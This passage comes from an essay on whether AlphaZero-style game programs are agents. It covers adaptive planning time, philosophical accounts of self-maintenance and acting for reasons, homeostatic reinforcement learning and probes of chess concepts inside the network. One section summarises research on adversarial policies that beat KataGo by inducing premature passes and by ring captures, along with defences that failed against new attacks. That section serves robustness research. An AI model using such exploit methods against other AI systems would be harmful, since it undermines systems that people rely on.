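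People also decide when to stop training. Nothing in AlphaZero estimates whether more training would be worth the extra computation. Silver and colleagues trained it for 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions, and lowered the learning rate three times. They mention that AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long and that they did not repeat the effort.

### A program that chooses how long to think

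A recent program makes one of these decisions itself. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which thinking uses up time. It froze the parameters of AlphaZero-style planners and trained a small additional network, the "gate", to choose how long each search should run.

In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game keeps moving while the program plans. The gate chooses between one and four frames of planning, with 32 simulations per frame. If it chooses four, the search runs 128 simulations while the planner's policy makes three quick moves without search. The search takes these moves into account, so it plans for the state the game will be in when the search ends. In the board games Speed Hex and Speed Go, the position stays the same while the program plans, but the player's clock runs down, and the gate's input includes the time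 left.

The gate learned from the results of games, with no separate penalty for planning. In Tetris it averaged 45.6 points, compared with 27.6 for the best fixed planning time. The gains in Pac-Man and Snake were smaller, at 10% and 11%. Every choice used the same number of simulations per frame, so the improvement in these three games came from better timing rather than more computation. In Speed Hex the gate's expected score was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the best fixed amount of search, and in Speed Go it was 0.59 compared with 0.51.

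The gate's choices were mostly sensible. In Tetris, it acted at once when the board was nearly empty and usually planned for longer when it was crowded. In Pac-Man, it reacted quickly when a ghost was close and reserved its longest searches for when the ghosts were far away. In the board games, when little time was left on the clock, it mostly picked the search that used the least computation.

This is a small transfer of control. Muppidi and colleagues chose the available planning times and how much clock time each simulation would take. The gate cannot select a fifth frame, pause the game or stop playing. But the transfer does weaken the separation between the program and its environment, because the program's computation changes the situation it will face. Emmy also faces this problem, unlike Alexei. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero's thinking has no effect on the position.

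### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A superhuman program can be unreliable even in a closed world, where the rules are exact and nothing from outside can interfere. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses AlphaZero's method with several additions.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. Unlike AlphaZero's search, the adversary's search used its opponent's network to predict the opponent's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo in particular would answer badly. This required running KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its parameters. To make learning possible, they began with early,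 weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

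They then trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a different weakness. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. Search helped less than one might expect:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
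| 4,096, without the passing rule | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but the evidence for the conclusion is still strong. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations, and that ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This probably explains why more search is not a complete remedy. The search allocates simulations using the network's policy and value estimates, and neither indicates any danger.

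AlphaZero is probably vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues describe parallel work by Timbers and others, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Humans can use the ring attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including at least one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

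A human who lost to the same trick several times would grow suspicious of the opponent. KataGo's parameters do not change between games, and it has no input for who the opponent is or what happened in earlier games, so it cannot adapt in this way and its developers have to make any correction.

They did try to teach it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Each defence worked against the attacks it had been trained on and failed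 against new ones:

| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
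| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat the new network too, which suggests that the old design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may never reach the positions it misjudges.

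The defences made attacks harder to find, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Still, Tseng and colleagues observe that human players can easily learn to handle all these variants of the ring. KataGo had the exact rules and was superhuman on average, but it did not learn a concept that a beginner can pick up from a short explanation.

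### Turning other problems into games

Marcus warned in 2018 that success at Go, chess and shogi might not carry over to other kinds of problem, and expected that each kind would need its own built-in machinery. The search turned out to be more general than that. MuZero used the same basic method for board games and Atari, and DeepMind went on to apply it and its relatives to practical and mathematical problems. But each time, engineers first had to turn the problem into something like a game:

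| System | State | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video compression | Data about the video and the frames compressed so far | One of 256 compression settings for the next frame | A win or loss against the program's own recent results |
| AlphaTensor | An array of numbers that represents the calculation still to be covered | Subtracting a simple array, which stands for one multiplication | −1 for every move |
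| AlphaProof | The statements that remain to be proved | A line of code in the proof language Lean | Whether Lean accepts the proof |

DeepMind's researchers defined all of this for the first two systems. For AlphaProof, they built on Lean, whose developers had already written the rules of valid proof and the program that checks proofs against them.

Video compression suits a planner because the frames share a limited amount of data, so using too much on early frames makes later ones look worse. DeepMind reported in 2022 that MuZero was choosing the compression settings for part of YouTube's traffic, where it reduced the amount of data by about 4% on average with no loss of quality. The videos came from the outside world, but MuZero only picked a number from 0 to 255 for each frame.

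AlphaTensor, also from 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the usual method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. When its researchers added a reward for speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster on that chip.

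In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices that also works with complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite computer programs, so its possible moves are far more varied than AlphaTensor's. People still set the objective by writing the code that scores the results.

AlphaProof has no fixed list of moves either, because a language model writes each step of a proof as text. Its world is still closed, because Lean's rules determine which steps are valid and what they lead to. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored as many points as a silver medallist. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. For the hardest ones, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them for days, but it made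 these exercises only to solve problems that people had set.

A year later, a version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the same competition. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language first. Without Lean to check each step, the competition's human graders had to decide whether the proofs were correct.

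## Self-maintenance, which the programs lack

AlphaZero can observe and act only within the game, so it does nothing to keep itself running. Dung's profile has no separate entry for self-maintenance, but one tradition in the philosophy of biology defines an agent as a system that acts to maintain itself. On that view, a bacterium is an agent and AlphaZero is not.

### Three conditions for a minimal agent

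In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from a description they expect everyone to accept: an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They turn this into three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, produces the membrane that separates it from everything else, so its boundary does not depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer, because the observer would also be an agent, whose boundary would need another observer, and so on.

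The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of what it does. This is hard to define in terms of energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistics don't help much either, since a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

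d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third applies only at certain times, when the system changes some of those conditions, *p*. For the diver, *p* includes contact with the ground. The leg muscles end that contact, and gravity then pulls the diver down. One weakness, which Barandiaran and colleagues admit, is that the modeler often decides what counts as a condition rather than an ordinary variable.

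The third condition is normativity, meaning that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it does not aim at anything. A cell has a norm because it is precarious, which means it falls apart unless certain reactions continue. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks.

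A system can be an individual and have its needs met without acting. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten meets both conditions, but only the cat is acting.

The full definition describes one kind of organisation that can satisfy all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network also adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

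Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio defend a similar theory of biological autonomy. By autonomy they mean self-maintaining organisation, whereas Dung means the ability to function without intervention. In Moreno and Mossio's theory, the parts of an organism maintain one another, and agency is the outward side of this organisation, through which the organism controls its interactions with its surroundings. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argue that the simplest organisms build themselves and act on the world through the same organisation, and that these two aspects of it can be separated only in thought.

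### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The standard example is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It makes a fairly straight run when they turn one way, and tumbles to face a random direction when they turn the other way. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

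The bacterium cannot turn towards sugar, but it can control how long it keeps going:

1. Sugar or another attractant binds to receptors on its surface.
2. The receptors reduce the activity of an enzyme inside the cell, which lowers the level of a protein signal that causes tumbling.
3. With less of this signal, the bacterium tumbles less often and continues in the same direction.
4. Chemical changes to the receptors act as a short memory, so the bacterium responds to the difference between the present concentration and that of a few seconds ago.

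Runs towards more sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium drifts up the gradient. It then uses the sugar as fuel and as material for building its parts, including those it used to find the sugar.

A bacterium that finds no food has only its internal reserves and the remains of dead cells. *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial envelope* describes how these eventually run out and the cell slowly deteriorates. Swimming also uses resources the cell needs to survive, around 10% of the total according to *To Move or Not to Move*, a 2026 review, which reports that some starving bacteria brake their motors or shed their flagella. Others keep searching. In *Risk–reward trade-off during carbon starvation generates dichotomy in motility endurance* (2025), some marine bacteria converted their own biomass into energy for swimming. They used about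 12,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per second to swim, slightly more than the estimated 10,000 per second that a starving *E. coli* needs for basic upkeep.

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that such a bacterium meets all three conditions. But they specify a bacterium whose movement depends on its metabolism, and researchers have disagreed about whether *E. coli* is one. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) review the evidence in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it can. Some mutants could still metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. The receptors seemed to respond to the chemical itself, regardless of whether it was useful to the cell.

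This is awkward for the theory because Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, acts as an external constraint on that system. By that standard, a receptor that responds to sugar whether or not the cell can use it looks a little like AlphaZero's scoring code. They leave the status of such reflex-like mechanisms open.

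Later findings support their case. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to imitations of its food that it cannot use, and when researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops being attracted to that one but not to others. Even *E. coli* does not rely entirely on surface receptors. *Sugar Influx Sensing by the Phosphotransferase System of Escherichia coli* (Somavanshi, Ghosh and Sourjik, 2016) shows that the transport system that brings several sugars into the cell also sends signals to the swimming machinery, and that these signals track the total inflow of sugar regardless of type. Across the nutrients tested, *E. coli* responded more strongly to those on which it grew faster (*R*² = 0.83). So *E. coli* responds partly to what it takes in, and to that extent it fits the theory.

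### AlphaZero under the same conditions

AlphaZero fails the individuality condition because people decide what belongs to it. They can count the network alone, or include the search, the rules and the chips, and nothing in the program makes one boundary the correct one.

AlphaZero's training has a circular structure that resembles a cell's, since the network guides the search and the search results reshape the network. But the parts do not need this loop to last. If DeepMind had stopped training halfway, the parameters would have stayed on a disk unchanged, and training could have resumed a year later. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that a frozen snapshot of a living system, by contrast, shows a dead one.

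AlphaZero comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. Its search determines its moves, and each move changes what the opponent can do next. But people start every game, and in chess they added a rule that determines when the program resigns. Barandiaran and colleagues regard the ability to break off an interaction as an extreme case of asymmetry, and AlphaZero lacks this ability in chess.

The scoring code sets the norm that AlphaZero's play has to meet. During training, wins and losses both slightly change the network's parameters, but neither affects the program's chances of survival. After training, results no longer change the parameters. If the character MuZero controls in an Atari game dies, the network is unharmed.

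AlphaZero depends on people to supply electricity, replace broken chips and keep backup copies. That alone does not rule it out as an agent, since a hospital patient may depend on others for food and even for breathing. But the patient's cells still turn the food and oxygen into living tissue, and no part of AlphaZero does anything comparable.

### The argument from having something at stake

These points add up to an argument against calling AlphaZero an agent:

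1. An agent acts according to norms, so its actions can succeed or fail.
2. The norms must be its own, which means that they come from its own organisation and not from a designer or observer.
3. An organisation produces norms only if it is precarious and has to act in certain ways to hold together.
4. AlphaZero's organisation is not precarious in this way.
5. AlphaZero therefore has no norms of its own and is not an agent.

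Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system should not serve as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside.

One might question the fourth step, because people tend to keep programs that do well. Crook notes in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that a video recommendation system pursues its objective well enough to remain in use. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's networks had to win a test match to replace their predecessors.

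But those networks did not play any differently because of the test. If DeepMind had rigged the computer so that losing a match destroyed it and ended the program, AlphaZero would still have chosen exactly the same moves. Something is at stake for a system, in the sense relevant to the argument, only if the system also regulates its behaviour in response to the threat.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a less convincing argument. It contrasts the bacterium, which constantly adapts to its environment, with AI systems confined to pre-programmed objectives. But a bacterium cannot choose its objective either, and AlphaZero learned far more about chess than a bacterium learns about sugar. A better contrast is that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive, whereas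 playing chess doesn't keep AlphaZero running.

The third step is the hardest to defend because many actions do not help the actor survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker deliberately goes without food. If all norms came from metabolism, the hunger striker would be failing by their own standard when they refused a meal.

Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this result by allowing other kinds of self-maintaining organisation. Habits, a coherent personality or a social identity can also need upkeep and produce their own norms. A hunger striker, for example, may be maintaining a political identity even though doing so harms their body. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this idea from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

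The wider view is more plausible, but it makes the boundary harder to draw. If a habit can count because practising it keeps it going, then AlphaZero's preference for a certain chess opening might count too, since self-play reinforces it. The best answer is that a habit fades without practice, while AlphaZero's preference remains in its stored weights until someone changes them.

A sceptic could also accept every fact about the cell and still reject the norm. The cell will die without sugar, but it doesn't obviously follow that it ought to find sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that it ought to do so for the sake of its own continued existence. That explains whose existence the norm serves, but the sceptic can still ask why continuing to exist should count as success and dying as failure.

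### Replies from Dung and Butlin

Dung requires an account of agency to be neutral about origin and material, so it should not rule out in advance that something built by engineers or made of silicon could be an agent. Otherwise, an AI system that matched a human in all its behaviour and functions would fail to be an agent merely because of what it was made of. Dung accepts that research might show that agency depends on a particular origin or material, but says this would have to be a discovery and not part of the definition.

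This requirement is a problem for anyone who makes being alive a condition of agency, but much less so for Barandiaran and colleagues, who consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that being alive is not one of their three conditions. A silicon system that maintained itself could satisfy them. The conditions exclude AlphaZero because of how it is organised, so an appeal to neutrality does not refute them.

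Dung's stronger reply is that a definition should be useful for comparing systems. Dung lists chess engines alongside living things as examples of minimal goal-directedness. This allows comparison of their other abilities, which a flat denial of agency would not. The drawback is that Dung's profile leaves out self-maintenance, and Crook's includes it only as part of the broader dimension of embodiment.

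Butlin sets the biological accounts aside and bases goals on learning from the consequences of actions. By this standard AlphaZero has goals. A bacterium, the biological accounts' standard example of a system with goals, apparently has none if its responses are entirely inherited, because its few seconds of memory do not let it learn which actions bring later benefits.

Both views have uncomfortable consequences. Defenders of the biological view must accept that a robot could hold conversations, make long-term plans and carry them out without being an agent, if a crew did all its maintenance. Dung and Butlin must accept that a system can have goals even if success and failure make no difference to its own existence. This accurately describes AlphaZero's situation, though many people will find it an odd kind of goal.

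### Building systems with needs

Some researchers have tried to give artificial systems something to maintain. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, named after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and other internal conditions within limits. In their model, the reward depends on the body's internal state rather than on a scoring rule, as in AlphaZero.

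The model gives each internal variable *h*ᵢ an ideal level *h*ᵢ*, called a set point. The drive *D* measures how far the whole state *H* is from the ideal, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

*D*(*H*) = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

*r*ₜ = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ₊₁)

The numbers *n* and *m* control how strongly large deviations count. Suppose both are 1 and energy is the only variable, with a set point of 100. If an animal at 60 eats a meal that adds 30, its drive falls from 40 to 10 and the reward is 30. If an animal at 95 eats the same meal, its drive rises from 5 to 25 and the reward is −20. AlphaZero, by contrast, always receives +1 for a win, however many games it has already won.

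Keramati and Gutkin also showed that seeking this reward keeps the body stable. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward is

Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ = *D*(*H*₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ*D*(*H*ₜ₊₁)

The starting drive *D*(*H*₀) is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to keep later drives low. The model accounts for some behaviour that looks like foresight. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that regularly receive it after a signal learn to warm up when the signal comes, before the alcohol has cooled them.

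Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went further in 2019 and proposed robots with vulnerable bodies. They suggested building them from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect threats to its own condition and act to avoid them. In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a related idea in software. Their network classified images such as handwritten digits, and its classifications could raise or lower its own learning rate. Accurate classification therefore helped the network stay able to learn. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, it adapted better than an ordinary network, especially when the changes were fast.

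Egbert and colleagues simulated a simple protocell with no reward or sensors. Inside it, a chemical helps produce more of itself from energy and raw material, and breaks down if supplies run out. The more of this chemical the cell contains, the more often it tumbles, so the cell stays roughly where it is when supplies are plentiful and keeps moving when they are short.

With this rule alone, the simulated cells gathered where they could feed and avoided a poison that interfered with their metabolism, though they could not detect the poison. They also stopped approaching a food when the experimenters blocked its use. In a world with two resources and a poison, they gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to run, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

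Whether such systems maintain themselves depends on how the regulated variable affects them. In a typical homeostatic reinforcement learning program, "energy" is a number in memory. If it reaches zero, the code may end the episode and start another, but the learning algorithm keeps running. If the programmers moved the set point from 100 to 500, the program would learn to pursue the new level. A mammal's set point for body temperature also came from outside, through evolution, but raising the animal's temperature by ten degrees would kill it, because the body that regulates the temperature also depends on it. The program's energy level matters only because someone wrote it into the reward, so it is another assigned objective.

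A robot that recharges its own battery is an intermediate case. If it fails to recharge, it stops, but its parts remain intact and someone can switch it on again. The 2022 network is intermediate in another way, because the variable it regulates affects its own ability to learn, although the experimenters designed it to do so.

The simulated protocell has a better claim than the homeostatic programs. Nobody gave it a target level, and if its central reaction dies out, the cell cannot restart it. Barandiaran and colleagues intend their definition to apply to simulations as well as to natural systems. One can object that the computer continues to update the cell's equations after its "death", and that people keep the computer running, but a real cell also depends on physical laws that it does nothing to maintain. If the definition does cover simulations, a simulated cell that can only move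 on or stay put is closer to having norms of its own than AlphaZero is.

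## Whether tree search is acting for reasons

AlphaZero examines hundreds of possible continuations before it chooses a move, although it maintains nothing. This distinguishes it from a simulated protocell, which may have norms of its own but doesn't work anything out before it moves. People do something similar to AlphaZero's search when they act for reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad is aware of a fact that counts in favour of taking it. Acting for reasons is central to Davidson's account of agency, and it seems further than any other dimension of Dung's profile from anything a game program could have.

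### Butlin's argument

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms and argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal one. Systems that also search forward with a model of their environment are, in Butlin's view, capable of something that one may reasonably call action for reasons. The argument runs as follows:

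1. Such a system represents which situations would follow from each action.
2. It also represents how good those situations are, given its goal.
3. It uses both kinds of information to choose an action.
4. Facts about what an action would lead to can count in favour of the action, given the goal.
5. The system therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions and acts on them, which is what acting for a reason is.

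Tree search fits this description well. When the search finds a strong reply to the policy's top-ranked move, as in the worked example, the program plays a different move. The reply is a fact that counts against the top-ranked move. The tree contains this fact as a branch with a low value, and without that branch the program would have played the top-ranked move.

AlphaZero sometimes acts on value estimates that are wrong, but this is a weak objection to saying it acts for reasons. People also act on false beliefs, and we still say they had their reasons. MuZero's case is a little less clear, because its branches record the opponent's reply and a predicted value but need not represent the resulting board.

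*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives lookahead an even larger role, arguing that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. A chess program with hand-written rules and a deep search would seem to qualify, although Butlin's account of goals excludes it because it has learned nothing.

### Dung's objection

Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. Dung's profile already includes this ability under goal-directedness, so crediting a program with intentionality as well would count the same ability twice.

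The reply rests on an older view that a reason for acting must be a mental state of the whole person, or something that such a state represents. When someone reaches for a cup, motor systems in the brain also select movements by their likely results, but the person can't reflect on these calculations or experience them. Dung argues that if weighing predicted outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, behaviour produced by such calculations might count as intentional action. Butlin acknowledges that many philosophers have a more demanding notion in mind.

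The comparison with motor control doesn't quite fit AlphaZero. A person's motor calculations serve a choice the person has made at a higher level. AlphaZero has no higher level, so its search is the only candidate for the program's own decision. This removes one reason to dismiss the search as a mere subsystem, but it doesn't establish that the decision belongs to a subject.

For Dung, acting for reasons requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons, which in turn requires representing them as reasons. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, similarly distinguish behaviour that merely conforms to reasons from behaviour that is governed by reasons and open to the agent's own review. AlphaZero's behaviour is clearly not governed by reasons in this sense. Its visit counts record how often the search tried each move, but no part of the program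 assesses whether a high count is a good reason to play a move.

Whether this matters depends on how much reflection acting for a reason requires. A dog that runs to the door when it hears its lead seems to have a reason for running, though it probably never examines it. Dung leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways for a system to own its reasons. It is harder to see how a system could act for reasons without beliefs or goal-directed control. Both philosophers attribute goal-directed control to programs of this kind, and psychologists have a test for it.

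### The outcome devaluation test

In the test, experimenters reduce the value of an outcome and then check whether the animal still works for it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran it on 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, rewards became available at irregular intervals of about 30 seconds. One group spent two days on this stage and the other spent seven.

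Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one day they drank the flavour they had been working for, which made it less attractive. On the other day they drank the second flavour, which controlled for the effect of being full. They then had ten minutes with the lever and received no rewards.

The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much on both days. In a further test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, and each press delayed it. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks.

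Withholding the reward is essential. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, which describes a similar test on rats, explains that this ensures the animals rely on what they already represent about their actions and the outcomes. If the drink kept arriving, even an animal acting purely from habit could gradually learn that pressing was now less worthwhile.

The overtrained mice had apparently kept their capacity for goal-directed control. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, these mice became sensitive to the change in value again. Habit and goal-directed control can coexist in one animal and compete to control its behaviour, much as a policy and a search both influence AlphaZero's moves.

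### Reversing win and loss

A comparable test for a game program would change what counts as success once training is over. As a thought experiment, suppose someone swaps +1 and −1 in AlphaZero's scoring code, leaves the network unchanged and starts a game of chess. A human player who learned of the change would immediately start losing on purpose, perhaps by giving up the queen.

AlphaZero would play the opening as before. The scoring code affects its search only when a simulation reaches a finished game, and in the opening almost none do. Every other value comes from the network, which still gives high values to positions that lead to wins under the old scoring. AlphaZero would therefore protect its queen, build up an advantage and play for checkmate.

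AlphaZero's behaviour would change once its search could reach checkmate. Suppose one move gives checkmate and has a prior of 0.9. The only alternative has a prior of 0.1 and keeps a winning position, which the network still values at 0.95. Every simulation through the checkmate now returns −1. With 800 simulations and an exploration constant of 1.25, the search would visit the checkmate about 16 times and the alternative about 784 times, so AlphaZero would play the alternative. If it kept avoiding checkmate, the game would probably end in a draw, which is worse under the new scoring than a loss, even though it could easily have lost.

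AlphaZero would therefore pass the test only in branches that reach the end of the game. In other branches it relies on stored values, as a habit does, though its network stores the values of positions rather than actions. A longer search would make the change happen earlier, because more branches would reach the end.

MuZero would fail the test completely. Its search never uses the real result, so it would keep delivering checkmate until someone retrained it on games with the new scores. It would behave like an overtrained mouse, even though it runs a tree search before every move.

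This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a mouse that has drunk its fill has felt the change, while neither program has any input that describes its objective. A chess player who hadn't been told about the new scoring would also keep trying to win. But the player could switch as soon as someone mentioned it, while the programs have no way to use such a message.

A different design, such as Lc0's, could do better. Lc0 gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and its value for a draw is adjustable. Suppose one move leads to a 20% chance of a win, 70% of a draw and 10% of a loss, and another to 40%, 20% and 40%. With draws worth 0, the first move has a value of 0.1 and the second a value of 0. If draws count as losses, the values become −0.6 and −0.2, and the preference reverses without retraining. This is goal-directed control in the strict sense, because Lc0 stores how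 likely each outcome is separately from how good it is, whereas AlphaZero's network merges the two into a single number.

### MuZero and a changed reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, carried out a related experiment in which MuZero did receive evidence of the change. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers gave it two possible endings. Reaching the hilltop earned 4 points, and coming to rest at the bottom earned 2.

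They first trained the program until it reliably chose the hilltop. They then cut the hilltop's reward to 1 and let the program practise only in a small area near the top that the car could not leave. There it could learn that the hilltop was now worth less, and it had already had the chance to learn about the bottom. An ideal planner would combine these facts and head for the bottom from anywhere, with no further training.

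The score, called regret, adds up how often the program still misses the better ending as training continues on the full task:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − *f*ᵢ) × Δ

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of successful runs in the *i*th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An ideal planner scores 0. MuZero scored 2,240 with its best settings and up to 6,120 with others. Sarsa(λ), which learns the values of actions without a model, scored 7,300.

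MuZero was therefore more flexible than a habit learner and clearly less flexible than a true planner. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that it falls short because it predicts what will happen if it keeps behaving as it did before. In a simpler grid task, a model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, while one that predicted five steps of the program's usual behaviour had a regret of 34,770. The evidence on MuZero itself is limited to one small task and a public reimplementation.

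### Go programs and insight in animals

Animal psychologists have also studied how to tell whether a creature thinks a problem through before acting. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) applies their standards to AlphaGo. In one classic task, a raven has to get food hanging from a perch on a long string by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and holding it underfoot. One raven pecked at the string a few times and then carried out about 30 steps without a mistake.

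On one interpretation, the raven had run through the sequence in its head. Halina attributes such insight to two abilities. Mental scenario building is trying out actions in imagination. Domain-general understanding is knowledge of properties such as weight and rigidity that applies to unfamiliar objects and situations.

AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its search can consider a move without playing it, explore moves that its training didn't favour, and reject a move that looked promising. AlphaGo also kept searching if its most-visited move did not have the highest value. Halina compares this to what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that can test its hypotheses internally instead of risking its life on them.

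It lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points, and in the Korean variant *bangneki*, the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points they lose by. Human players can usually adapt to these variants, and to the changes of board size that Marcus discusses, but AlphaGo could not. Halina extends this point to AlphaZero.

The standards are strict for animals too. A crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food. But she sometimes then used the wrong end, and biologists later found that her species makes hooked tools in the wild, so her success may have owed less to understanding than it seemed.

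Halina doesn't conclude that AlphaGo is uncreative, since it changed how professionals think about Go. AlphaGo could also have reasons for its moves despite lacking general understanding, just as someone who knew only chess could have a good reason to move a bishop. But this limitation does affect whether the program has beliefs, because we would expect a belief to be usable for more than one purpose.

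### Chess concepts inside the network

The network could in theory evaluate positions in terms that mean nothing to a human player. To test whether it does, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, labelled positions from 100,000 human games with chess concepts such as king safety, mobility and the threat of checkmate. They then trained simple probes to predict each label from the activations in each of the network's 20 main layers, at many stages of training.

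The probes detected many of the concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. One was Stockfish 8's overall evaluation. The probes' accuracy on this is measured by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. After ten layers, it was above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. Accuracy on many concepts began to climb at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

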